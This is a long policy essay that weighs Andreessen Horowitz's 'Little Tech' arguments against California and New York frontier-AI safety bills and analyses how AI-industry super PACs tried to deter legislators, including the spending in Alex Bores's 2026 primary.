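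The antitrust meaning also had a supporter in government, Lina Khan, who then chaired the Federal Trade Commission. In *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan* (Khan, 2024), delivered to Y Combinator's founders three weeks after the a16z essay appeared, she said that startups struggled because dominant companies controlled the talent, computing power and data they needed. She didn't mention safety rules as an obstacle. Her agency also reviewed mergers, and blocked acquisitions were among Andreessen and Horowitz's complaints.

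The two camps do agree about open models. Tan thought fears of misuse had "proven to be overblown" and that a law closing off AI development would be far more dangerous. Y Combinator also opposed SB 1047. An investor can therefore want much stricter rules for Google and Apple and still dislike the safety bills, so a legislator can't learn much about someone's position just from their use of the phrase "Little Tech."

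### Regulating use and leaving development to Congress

In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (January 2025), Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, explained the slogan that sums up its position. He argued that the law punishes a person who hurts someone with a hammer but has no special rules for making hammers. Prosecutors should likewise use existing laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection against people who cause harm with AI, he wrote, though they might need more money and technical training to do it. He argued that rules on how companies build models would raise costs for startups without changing whether a criminal faces punishment.

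The firm then matched this distinction to the division of power between Washington and the states. a16z's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* assigned laws on the design, construction and performance of models to the federal government. a16z's *Who Regulates AI?* left states to police harmful uses within their borders. Under this scheme, a state could punish someone who used a model to commit fraud but could not make the developer test the model first. Every catastrophic-risk bill puts duties on developers, so the scheme rules out even the mildest state bills.

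a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* did propose something for Congress to do about catastrophic risk. A federal office would test models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or the ability to evade human control. But the plan contains no duty on developers to act on the results.

Perault's history is also selective. Governments have mostly left software development alone, but they regulate how companies build cars and aircraft and how they make drugs. The firm's own examples show this. McCune (2025), in *The Precautionary Empire*, complained that a patchwork of state and federal rules had slowed early aviation until Congress centralized regulation in 1938. That is a good argument for having one regulator, but aviation's regulator also oversees how companies build planes. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, warned on the firm's podcast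 of "nationwide chaos" if California could redesign car engines. California has set its own vehicle emissions standards for decades, with federal permission.

A more serious problem is that punishment comes too late for some harms. In the 2025 Cognitive Revolution interview *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, Nathan Labenz asked Perault what good it would do to fine a laboratory after a leaked virus had killed ten million people. Perault answered that society had not shut down research on dangerous viruses after COVID, because the same research helps stop them. He also doubted that publishing a safety protocol prevents many accidents.

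He may well be right about published protocols, but that is a reason to think SB 53 is too weak, not that punishing companies afterwards would work better. No company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, so the threat of a lawsuit deters companies less than the size of the harm would justify.

The slogan is also an odd fit for startups. Most of them build applications on models that somebody else trained, so a law on hiring software or chatbots is much more likely to reach them than a law on frontier developers. In a16z's *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, Perault said that he wants penalties for actual harm, and that the real burden on startups comes from impact assessments and audits. This answers part of the objection, but a startup that sells AI hiring software would still have more to fear from a Colorado-style discrimination law, which regulates use, than from anything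 in SB 53.

### The argument that safety rules protect incumbents

Andreessen and Horowitz's broader worry is regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules so that new competitors can't afford to follow them. Applied to the safety bills, the argument runs like this:

1. Most compliance costs are fixed, so they don't shrink in proportion to the company.
2. A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's money and staff.
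3. The safety bills reach small companies, either directly or through the models they build on.
4. The bills therefore protect incumbents from competition.

The claim about fixed costs is plausible, because a company needs lawyers and engineers to write a safety protocol whether it has 50 employees or 50,000. Perault pointed out in the Technology Policy Institute's *Little Tech, Big Challenges* that a small company has to take those people away from building and selling its product.

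The size of these costs is much less clear. McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, compared the bills to the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened financial regulation in 2010, but he didn't estimate their costs. He wrote that more than a thousand community banks have closed since the act passed, while the biggest banks have grown. But the number of American banks had been falling since the 1980s, so the closures alone don't show how much the law contributed.

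The firm's own federal plan suggests that one of SB 53's requirements would cost startups little. The plan would have developers of base models publish "AI model facts": who built the model, its release date, the period its training data covers, its intended uses, the kinds of input and output it handles, its languages and its terms of use. SB 53 requires nearly the same list from frontier developers below its revenue threshold, but adds a way to contact the developer and leaves out the dates of the training data.

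The claim that the bills burden small companies more rests mostly on the fact that a fixed cost takes up a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. Suppose, for illustration, that complying with SB 1047 took five full-time employees at $300,000 each and a $500,000 audit, or $2 million a year. That would be 0.4% of revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year and 20% for one that brings in $10 million.

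Lawmakers can deal with this by exempting small companies, and Perault accepts the principle. He told Labenz that revenue thresholds are clearly the way to identify companies that can bear the costs. He thought training-cost thresholds were a poor substitute, and cited a technical colleague who had told him that "every model costs $100 million to build." That can't be true of every model, since Perault worried in the same answer about startups that train several $25 million models.

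A company that trains a model above SB 1047's threshold has spent over $100 million on computing power, so $2 million for compliance looks small by comparison. Perault conceded that computing costs are already a barrier to entry, but asked why lawmakers would want to add another. He has a point about staff, because five people would be an eighth of a forty-person company, however much money it had raised.

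The claim that the bills reach small companies at all is the weakest part of the argument. SB 1047 exempted almost everyone below its spending thresholds, as thezvi stressed, and supporters of the RAISE Act expected it to cover roughly ten companies.

Perault's reply is the firm's strongest argument. He said that a rule for only a handful of companies was "the thing we fear most," because it treats a concentrated market as normal and helps keep it that way. The firm wants a founder with ten engineers to be able to build at the frontier. Labenz answered that computing costs had already limited the frontier to between three and ten companies. They disagree about the future of the technology. If training frontier models stays extremely expensive, the rules will exclude few companies that the cost hasn't already excluded.

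The firm's broad use of the word "startup" adds to the confusion. In its recommendations for the federal AI action plan, a16z wrote that all the recent cutting-edge AI products had come from startups and not from Big Tech incumbents, which could be true only if OpenAI and Anthropic counted as startups. The word then includes some of the richest companies the bills were written to cover, one of which a16z partly owns.

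Small companies could also suffer indirectly. Khan told Y Combinator's founders that open-weight models let a startup spend its money on a product instead of training, and protect it from sudden price increases. SB 1047's ban on risky releases might have led a cautious company to keep its next model closed, and then even startups with no obligations under the bill could not have built on it for free.

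This was the strongest complaint startups had about SB 1047, though McCune exaggerated it when he wrote that the bill proposed "banning open source." It also applied to the original RAISE Act, but not to SB 53 or the final RAISE Act. Both of those laws let a developer publish its weights if it meets the disclosure duties.

A bill with a revenue threshold doesn't necessarily protect incumbents. SB 53 imposes most of its costs on the largest developers and spares their smaller rivals, which if anything helps the rivals a little. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, which they probably wouldn't have done if they had expected it to protect them. A defender of the protection theory could reply that a large company may oppose a bill that raises its costs even if the bill hurts competitors more. That is possible, but the defender would then be counting Anthropic's support as evidence for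 the theory without counting other large companies' opposition as evidence against it.

In 2026, McCune described a more convincing way regulatory capture could happen. If regulators approved tests designed by the ten biggest laboratories, those laboratories could choose tests that no newcomer could pass. Neither state has such a system, but SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they use "industry-consensus best practices," and the largest companies will probably have the most say in what those are.

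### What three companies would owe

Three hypothetical companies illustrate the bills' thresholds. The first has 40 employees and $6 million in annual revenue. It takes an open model that another developer trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and spends $200,000 on computing power to fine-tune it for reading medical records. The other two each train their own model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, at a cost of $120 million per model. Last year, one had revenue of $499 million and the other $501 million.

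SB 1047's two main thresholds imply a price of one dollar per 10¹⁸ operations. At that price, the startup's $200,000 buys 2 × 10²³ operations, 1/150 of the bill's computing threshold for fine-tuned models. The $200,000 is also 1/50 of the cost threshold for those models, and the startup would have had to pass both to be covered.

| Law or bill | Startup that fine-tunes | Developer with $499 million in revenue | Developer with $501 million in revenue |
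|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Nothing | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, testing, ban on unsafe release, yearly audit, 72-hour incident reports; fines up to $12 million, then $36 million, if a violation harms or endangers people | The same |
| SB 53 | Nothing | Basic report on each new model, incident reports, honesty about catastrophic risk, whistleblower protection | All of that, plus a safety framework, risk summaries and an anonymous reporting channel for staff; fines up to $1 million per violation |
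| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | Nothing | Safety protocol, ban on unsafe release, 72-hour incident reports; fines up to $10 million, then $30 million | The same |
| RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | Nothing | Basic report on each new model, 72-hour incident reports, honesty about catastrophic risk | All of that, plus a safety framework, risk summaries, an ownership filing and a fee; fines up to $1 million, then $3 million |

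The final California and New York laws are best read as counting only the computing power that the startup itself uses. Both laws count the computing power of the original training run along with that of any later fine-tuning, so a startup that fine-tunes a frontier model could appear to be covered. But New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power to train the model, and California's definition has the same wording. Cooley still advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the New York law covers them, so the startup may have to pay for legal advice even if the law doesn't apply to it.

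Under SB 1047, the startup also wouldn't have inherited the original developer's liability. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill would have voided contracts that shifted liability onto a customer in return for access to a model.

The bills differ greatly for the developer with $499 million in revenue. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act had no revenue threshold, so this company would have had the same duties as Google. So would a forty-person company with hardly any revenue that had raised enough money for a $120 million training run. Perault worries about exactly this kind of startup, and his criticism of those two bills was fair.

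SB 53 requires far less of the company, though the company would still have to produce the basic report, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out. The civil penalty clause, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller company that skipped its report would break the law but not face a fine under that clause. Its employees could still sue over retaliation.

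A developer whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million must write a framework that covers ten topics, review it every year, and explain any important change within 30 days. A company might hold back its growth to avoid these duties, but it would be silly to give up much revenue to get out of writing a few documents.

Revenue alone doesn't trigger any obligations, so a software company with $600 million in revenue that only fine-tunes other people's models, as the startup does, has none either. The revenue total includes affiliates, meaning companies under common control, so a large company can't avoid the threshold by training its models in a small subsidiary. A minority investment from a venture capital firm normally wouldn't make a startup an affiliate.

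The original RAISE Act, New York State Senate's *S. 6953-B*, put its duties on a "large developer," which had to have spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. A startup with $30 million in capital couldn't have met that condition. Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) overlooked it in concluding that such a startup would have to write full safety protocols once it had spent more than the bill's $5 million threshold on distilling a model.

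Perault worried that several $25 million models would add up to the $100 million threshold. Ordinary models at that price didn't count toward it because they weren't frontier models. Distilled models did count, and five of them would have cost $125 million. The problem was therefore real, but only for a startup that spent heavily on distillation, and the 2026 amendments removed it.

The thresholds could change. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from 2027, though it can't make them itself. According to SB 53's findings, models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and "additional legislation may be needed at that time." This gives startup investors some reason to think the exemption won't last. That is a reason to oppose a later bill, but a fairly weak reason to oppose SB 53.

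### An investor speaking for its own portfolio

Dave Karpf, who studies digital politics at George Washington University, replied to the essay within a week in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (2024). He called the essay a "VC wish list" and argued that the firm wants whatever suits its investments. In his view, it wants crypto to regulate itself because it holds crypto companies, and it wants the government to leave AI alone because it holds AI startups.

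His best evidence is the complaint about blocked acquisitions. Someone who mainly wanted startups to challenge Big Tech would be unlikely to demand that Big Tech be free to buy them. Karpf said in Gazetteer SF's *Mr. Tan goes to Washington* that the point is "making sure VCs have the exit opportunities they want," meaning chances to sell their stakes at a profit. He made the same criticism of Tan, even though Tan wants stronger antitrust law.

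Karpf is probably right about the motive, but an argument can be sound even if the person making it stands to profit. Anyone can confirm from the text of SB 1047, for example, that it had no revenue exemption. The firm's interest matters more for claims outsiders can't easily check, such as how many startups a law would put out of business, and it is reasonable to ask for numbers before believing those.

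McCune has made the same kind of accusation against safety advocates, calling them a case of "baptists and bootleggers," an economist's phrase for sincere reformers and profiteers who support the same law. He wrote that advocacy groups take money from philanthropists and from established corporations that gain when competition suffers, but he named none of the corporations. Anthropic's $20 million for Public First Action came five months later and fits the description better than anything he cited. But Anthropic's profits are no more reason to reject the case for the bills than a16z's are to reject the case against them.

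Perault has also argued that the firm's interest makes it more careful. He told Labenz that its funds last ten years, so it would lose money if AI boomed for a year and then collapsed because the products had hurt people. This gives the firm good reason to care about fraud and unsafe chatbots, which could put customers off AI. It is a weaker reason to care about catastrophes, because the firm can lose only what it invested, while most of the harm would fall on other people.

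## How AI super PACs are meant to deter lawmakers

In 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz promised to oppose politicians who didn't side with startups. A year later they became the largest donors to Leading the Future, the super PAC network that went on to spend about $8 million against Alex Bores. The spending could help keep Bores out of Congress, but the donors would gain far more if it also discouraged many other legislators from backing bills like the RAISE Act.

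### What the committees may do and must disclose

Two court rulings in 2010 made super PACs possible. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court let corporations and unions spend without limit on elections. A federal appeals court then removed the limits on contributions to groups that only make independent expenditures, meaning ads and other spending that support or oppose a candidate but aren't coordinated with any campaign. A super PAC can't give money to a candidate, and it must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). But the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* points out that a donor may be another organization, so the original source of the money can stay hidden.

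Super PACs also can't take money from federal contractors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractors Must Consider What Crosses Pay-to-Play Line*. The FEC does not apply that ban to state and local elections, so a federal contractor can fund committees in those elections if state law allows it.

The AI networks usually pair their super PACs with a nonprofit organized under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. Such a group can lobby without limit and campaign for candidates as long as campaigning isn't its primary activity, as Chung (2025) explains in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*. Lawyers have typically taken that to mean that campaigning must make up less than half of the group's spending. The group generally doesn't have to name its donors publicly, and critics call the undisclosed gifts "dark money."

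The line between campaigning and education is unclear. One pro-safety nonprofit ran an ad that said New Jersey needed leaders like Representative Josh Gottheimer and urged voters to call him about AI safeguards. The ad didn't tell anyone how to vote, so it doesn't necessarily count as campaigning.

### Allies, access and threats

Some political spending is meant to change who wins elections. The Texas Tribune (2026) described Leading the Future's Republican arm as trying to install members of Congress who favor lighter regulation. This approach gets expensive because the donor has to pay for each seat separately.

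Other donors mainly want access to whoever wins, and an ordinary corporate PAC suits this purpose. Anthropic formed one in April 2026 that can accept at most $5,000 a year from each employee, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) describes the industry's gifts to President Trump's inaugural committee as a much larger attempt to win favor.

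Deterrence can save a donor money because the same dollar can be used to threaten many politicians. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan 2013) gives an example in which an interest group donates $2,000 to the stronger candidate in a race and threatens to give $10,000 to her opponent if she refuses to support its policy. She then has as much reason to cooperate as if the group had offered her $12,000 and made no threat. If she cooperates, the group keeps the $10,000 and can use it to threaten someone else.

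They used this to explain why industries seem to gain so much from such small contributions. The American sugar industry gained about $1 billion from federal policy in 1998 but contributed only $2.8 million over that two-year election cycle. Its PACs also held $800,000 in reserve. If they could credibly threaten to spend all of it against the stronger candidate in any of the 435 House races, the threats would add up to $348 million. Legal limits on contributions made the real threat much smaller, but super PACs have no such limits.

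In the model, candidates know exactly what the group will do, so the group never has to carry out its threat. Real legislators have to guess, and a new super PAC may need to attack someone before they believe its threat.

Leading the Future's spending looks partly like deterrence. The super PAC made $37.6 million in independent expenditures during the 2026 cycle, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a profile based on FEC records. About 78% supported candidates, which fits an effort to elect allies or make friends. The other 22% opposed candidates, almost entirely Bores. Spending so much of the negative budget on one of 435 House seats makes more sense as a warning to other lawmakers than as a way to change how Congress votes. Its funders may also have thought that Bores would be an unusually effective opponent if elected.

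### Why the ads seldom mention AI

The blogger danieleth, in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, described the strategy that Leading the Future took from the crypto industry. The super PAC's ads praise or attack a candidate over whatever voters in the district care about most, such as health care or inflation, rather than trying to persuade anyone that the industry is right about AI.

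It makes sense for AI super PACs to run attack ads about issues other than AI, because polls consistently show that voters in both parties want more AI regulation. Attacking a candidate for regulating AI companies might therefore win her votes. A super PAC can hurt her with an ad about health care instead, and other legislators learn the real reason for it from news coverage and the super PAC's own statements.

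The first ad against Bores, which attacked him over the RAISE Act, was an exception. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* reported that Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, spent $118,350 against him in the first week. That is a small sum for a Manhattan congressional race, but it was enough to get the threat into the news.

### Leading the Future

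The network launched in August 2025 with plans to spend $100 million, starting in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. Its launch statement, quoted in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States, "and those who support that agenda," a phrase close to an open threat.

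The two leaders of Leading the Future come from different parties. Josh Vlasto worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo and is also a spokesman for Fairshake, the crypto network that the group copied. Zac Moffatt ran digital operations for Mitt Romney and co-founded the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory. They described their group as the "counterforce" to "a vast force" that wanted to slow AI down and create a patchwork of regulation.

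The lead super PAC collects most of the money and passes it to Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and American Mission, which works in Republican ones. It also sent $3 million to a state-level committee in Florida in early 2026. A fourth super PAC, Building the Future, began running ads in October 2026 for candidates who support data centers, an issue that has little to do with catastrophic-risk bills.

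Four donors gave $75 million of the $80.8 million that Citation Needed found in the super PACs' filings. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $12.5 million in August 2025 and the same again in February 2026. Greg Brockman and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million. The investor Ron Conway gave $500,000, and the AI company Perplexity gave $100,000.

In April 2026 the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) showed $75.5 million for the lead super PAC at the end of March. Some of the difference may be unpaid pledges or money in the affiliated nonprofit, which outsiders can't check. Either way, a large announced total helps deter legislators, because they respond to what they think the network can spend.

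Build American AI, a nonprofit led by former Targeted Victory executive Nathan Leamer, runs issue campaigns and has sent candidates a questionnaire about AI policy. A questionnaire can help a donor find allies, but it also shows candidates that someone is tracking their answers.

Vlasto and Moffatt say they support candidates who want a "national regulatory framework" that creates jobs and protects users. Such a framework could be stricter than California's law or require almost nothing. Build American AI opposed state-level regulation and urged Congress to adopt the White House's March 2026 plan, according to Common Dreams. That plan called for preempting state laws. The network says it supports rules on children's safety and privacy, but it wants to take most AI regulation away from the state legislators who have been passing the laws.

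### Meta's committees and Innovation Council Action

Meta built its own network, aimed mostly at state elections. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reported that Meta put $45 million into the American Technology Excellence Project to fight state AI bills around the country. It reported another $65 million for two committees, Forge the Future for Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow for Democrats. Futurism's *Influencer Era* gave $65 million as the planned budget of the American Technology Excellence Project alone, so the two sums can't safely be added. Meta has a separate committee for California.

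State races matter for deterrence because most sponsors of state AI bills never run for Congress. A federal super PAC can frighten legislators like Bores or Wiener, who want seats there. Those content to stay in state office have more to fear from a committee that will fund challengers in state races, which usually cost much less than congressional ones.

Innovation Council Action, which David Sacks backs, is closer to the White House. It plans to score lawmakers on how far they support Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help or oppose. The Next Web's *AI companies are spending hundreds of millions on the midterms* (2026) put the group's pledged spending at around $100 million. The group is a 501(c)(4), so campaigning can't be its main activity. Its scorecard is still a good way to threaten lawmakers, because it shows them in advance which votes could lead the group to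 oppose them.

### Public First and the limits on Anthropic's money

The opposing network, Public First, appeared a few months after Leading the Future. Two former members of Congress run it: Brad Carson, a Democrat from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a Republican from Utah. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, has ties to three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy for Democratic races, Defending Our Values for Republican races, and a bipartisan PAC also called Public First.

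The nonprofit Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Its organizers attributed a recent surge in donations to a backlash against the pro-industry super PACs. Most of its donors are unknown, so it is open to the same complaint about hidden money as its opponents.

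Its best-known donor is Anthropic, which followed its February gift with another $20 million in July 2026. Anthropic (2026) said that neither gift could be used to influence a federal, state or local election. Many news outlets had assumed that the first would pay for election ads. Anthropic disclosed the limit on that gift only after a reporter asked whether it complied with the ban on political contributions by federal contractors, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*.

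Individual employees face no such restriction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the network's super PACs, and several of the company's researchers gave hundreds of thousands of dollars each, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. The three super PACs spent $23.3 million, of which $13.2 million went to supporting Bores and only about $838,000 to opposing any candidate.

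Public First is therefore mostly trying to protect bill sponsors, and Carson promised that "no elected official will stand alone" when they back AI safeguards. Transformer pointed out that the confusion over Anthropic's gift had helped, because it made the group look able to match Leading the Future without spending the money. The same article called the group "a paper tiger," which was fair in the spring, when its super PACs had spent only $3.5 million, but looks too harsh given what they spent later.

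### When a threat is worth obeying

A legislator deciding whether to sponsor a bill can compare what she gains with what she risks. Sponsoring is worthwhile when

V > p × L

where V is the value to her of sponsoring the bill, p is the chance that a super PAC targets her for it, and L is how much she expects to lose if it does. All three can be put in terms of her next election. If V is 3, she would accept a chance of winning that is three percentage points lower in return for sponsoring the bill.

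Suppose, for illustration, that V is 3, that she has a 20% chance of being targeted, and that an attack would cut her chance of winning by 25 points. Her expected loss is 0.2 × 25, or 5 points. That is more than V, so she leaves the bill alone without the super PAC having spent anything on her.

Now suppose a rival funder would defend her and undo 12 points of the damage, or the attack would bring her free publicity worth 8 points. The table shows what happens. All the numbers are invented.

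| Situation | Chance of being targeted | Loss if targeted | Expected cost | Value of sponsoring | Does she sponsor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat alone | 20% | 25 | 5.0 | 3 | No |
| Free publicity | 20% | 17 | 3.4 | 3 | No |
| Rival funder | 20% | 13 | 2.6 | 3 | Yes |
| Rival funder and free publicity | 20% | 5 | 1.0 | 3 | Yes |
| Threat alone, but voters reward the bill | 20% | 25 | 5.0 | 6 | Yes |

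With these numbers, the threat stops working once the expected loss from an attack falls below 15 points. The rival doesn't have to match the super PAC dollar for dollar or save every candidate it supports. If publicity and the rival's money more than offset the attack, being targeted helps a legislator, and an ambitious one might hope for it.

Each sponsor's risk also depends on how many others sign on. Suppose the super PAC can afford to attack only two legislators and picks them at random. With 16 sponsors, each faces an expected loss of about 3.1 points, slightly more than the bill is worth to her. With 17, the expected loss falls to about 2.9 points and they can all go ahead, but it is hard to get the first few to sign.

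A super PAC that wants to make an example of someone will probably choose the bill's lead sponsor. If the sponsor's chance of being targeted is 80%, he should go ahead only if he expects to lose less than 3.75 points. Deterrence is therefore likely to work better on people considering whether to write the next bill than on those who merely vote for it.

### What could weaken the threat

For the threat to work, legislators have to believe that the super PAC has the money and will use it against them. They can't measure p or L, so they will probably judge by what happened to someone they have heard of. Bores lost his primary, and a nervous legislator may remember only the loss, even though Public First spent more to help him than Leading the Future spent to hurt him.

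Deterrence also requires lawmakers to believe that backing down will keep them safe. Leading the Future kept attacking Bores after he had accepted a much weaker RAISE Act. This may have discouraged legislators from starting such a fight, but it also gave those already in a fight less reason to compromise. The network's aims are also vague, so a sponsor can't easily tell how mild a bill has to be to avoid attack.

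A super PAC's threat is stronger when voters don't know or care about a bill, because the bill's sponsor gets little credit for it and the super PAC can attack her over something else without anyone asking why. Heavy spending tends to undo this advantage by making the super PAC itself news. Bores campaigned on Leading the Future's opposition to him, and he later said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI," according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarized an investigation by The Intercept.

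danieleth predicted soon after Public First launched that a rival funder would weaken the threat even with less money. The first ads in a race usually do more than later ones, so the smaller network should get more for each dollar. Politicians with donors on both sides can also more easily side with the voters. And they had always known that technology companies could spend heavily, so the surprise was that the other side could raise serious money too.

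These are good reasons to doubt that money alone will settle the issue. But danieleth assumed that Public First could spend most of its money on elections, and the limits on Anthropic's gifts make that doubtful. A rival also has to be reliable to counter the threat, and a legislator considering a bill this year can't be sure that Public First will still have money, or still consider her race important, when she next runs.

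### The case against this kind of spending

Brendan Fischer of the Campaign Legal Center, a campaign-finance reform group, told Transformer that a few megadonors were pressuring officeholders to follow the industry's agenda "regardless of what voters actually want." The center counted over $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and dark money groups before the midterms. That total includes Anthropic's donations, so not all of it was given to oppose regulation.

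Campaign Legal Center has also accused Leading the Future of hiding how it spends its money. *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* describes the center's complaint to the FEC, which alleged that Think Big had paid 96.8% of its reported disbursements to one newly formed company and American Mission had paid 94.4% to another. Both companies were formed on the same day. The center said that more established consultants had almost certainly done the work, and suggested that the super PACs may have hidden the consultants' names to spare them public scrutiny.

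Supporters of the spending reply that it is legal, that they disclose part of it, and that other industries defend their interests in the same way. Defenders of super PACs in general see them as a form of free speech. The donors have a point that a company facing a law is entitled to argue against it, and safety advocates are using the same kinds of committees. Their case is weaker when the ads avoid the subject the donors care about, because voters then never hear the donors' argument.

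Reformers want better disclosure, stricter rules to keep super PACs independent of campaigns, and eventually an end to unlimited spending. Disclosure would help voters judge the ads, but it would do little to stop deterrence, since a super PAC that wants to frighten legislators needs them to know who is paying and why. Limits on contribution size would do more. In Chamon and Kaplan's model, such limits always weaken an interest group's influence because they shrink the threat, even if the group responds by giving more money openly. The 2010 rulings rule out these limits for super PACs unless the courts overturn them or the country amends the Constitution.

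## What the super PAC spending achieved in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future spent $8.2 million to keep Alex Bores out of Congress. He lost his primary in June 2026, but it is doubtful that the spending caused his defeat. The network then lost the general election contest on which it spent the most, one of its main donors stopped giving, and it finished the cycle with more than $20 million unspent. Some evidence suggests that the spending frightened other politicians, but it is limited and comes largely from people with a stake in whether it did.

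### The primary in New York's 12th district

Five candidates ran in the Democratic primary in Manhattan. Micah Lasher, a state assemblyman who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, won with 39% of the vote. Bores, who had led the work on the act in the Assembly, came second, a few thousand votes behind.

Press reports differ on how much AI money went into the race. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counted $27 million, with $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $21.3 million. Both totals can be right, because Sledge included only the Leading the Future and Public First networks, while Rogelberg also included other super PACs that support AI safety laws. The biggest donor outside the two networks was Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor. He pledged $3.5 million, according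 to Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*.

Estimates of Public First's own share also vary. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* put it at roughly $12 million days after the vote, and Stan's (2026) *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* put it at about $15 million. The preferable figure is $13.2 million, from Citation Needed's tally of federal filings.

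| Source | Date | For Bores | Against Bores | Groups counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Early June | $5.5 million | $4.2 million | All AI super PACs |
| Brown and colleagues | June 17 | Over $10 million | $7.6 million | Groups partly funded by Anthropic; Leading the Future |
| Politico | Late June | Over $18 million | $8 million | All AI super PACs |
| Rogelberg | June 26 | $19 million | $8 million | All AI super PACs |
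| Sledge | October 29 | $21.3 million for both sides together | | Public First and Leading the Future |
| Stan | November 5 | About $15 million | Over $8.1 million | Public First and Leading the Future |
| Citation Needed | End of the cycle | $13.2 million | $8.2 million | Public First and Leading the Future |

The best estimate is therefore $8.2 million against Bores and $18 to $19 million for him. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) supports this total. It reported that crypto and AI super PACs spent $105.6 million on three races. Subtracting the spending on the Ohio and Nebraska Senate races leaves about $27 million for this one. That $27 million is about a third of the $79 million that AI super PACs spent on all House and Senate races.

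Bores's supporters did not outspend his opponents until the last weeks. Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million when Public First's Democratic arm put in its first $450,000 in February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By June 8, Leading the Future's Democratic arm had spent $6.47 million on the race, according to the FEC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026). Public First's arm had spent $3.9 million by June 5, according to a second FEC report. Two smaller pro-Bores groups had added about $2.5 million by then, so the sides were roughly level with about two weeks to go.

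Public First's arm then spent over $9 million more. Late ads usually have less effect than early ones, so Bores's large advantage in total spending probably overstates how much the money helped him.

The totals also leave out $10 million that Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, spent supporting Lasher. That money had no obvious connection with AI, but it still paid for ads that voters saw. Together with Leading the Future's $8.2 million, it brought the outside spending that helped Lasher to $18.2 million, about as much as Bores's side spent.

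### Whether the money beat Bores

Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that it would try to stop Bores, and he lost. The margin was small enough that $8 million of attack ads could have made the difference. Adam Kovacevich, the head of Chamber of Progress, dismissed the safety advocates who called the result a kind of victory, telling Politico, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed."

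But Lasher was already the favorite, according to Rogelberg, and he had Bloomberg's money. Leading the Future didn't claim credit for the result. Its election-night statement praised "strong and smart guardrails" on AI and did not mention Bores by name. A group that wants to frighten legislators would normally advertise a win, so its leaders may have thought that boasting would do them more harm than good.

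Safety advocates argue that Leading the Future's attacks turned Bores from an obscure candidate into a contender. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, one of SB 1047's sponsors, said that Bores had polled in the single digits before the super PAC got involved, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, also wrote the day before the vote that Bores had gained support after the attacks. His campaign cited the attacks when asking for money. His spokesperson said in City & State (2026) that "the worst people in America" were spending $10 million against him, though the network had only threatened to spend that much at the time.

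The rise in the polls is weaker evidence than Calvin suggests. Little-known candidates often start in the single digits, and any who become contenders rise from there. Some of Bores's gain must have come from the ads that supported him, though much of the money for those ads arrived because Leading the Future had attacked him. Bores would probably have finished further behind if the network had ignored him, but polls cannot separate the damage done by the attacks from the publicity and rival money they brought him.

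The result may also be weak evidence about AI policy, because the winner, Lasher, held views similar to Bores's. Lasher supports a moratorium on new data centers, which Bores did not. In his victory speech he told the "two big AI companies" that he wouldn't be taking his cues from either of them. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it wasn't "crazy to argue" that Leading the Future should have backed Bores. If the donors wanted a friendlier member of Congress, their spending failed to achieve that.

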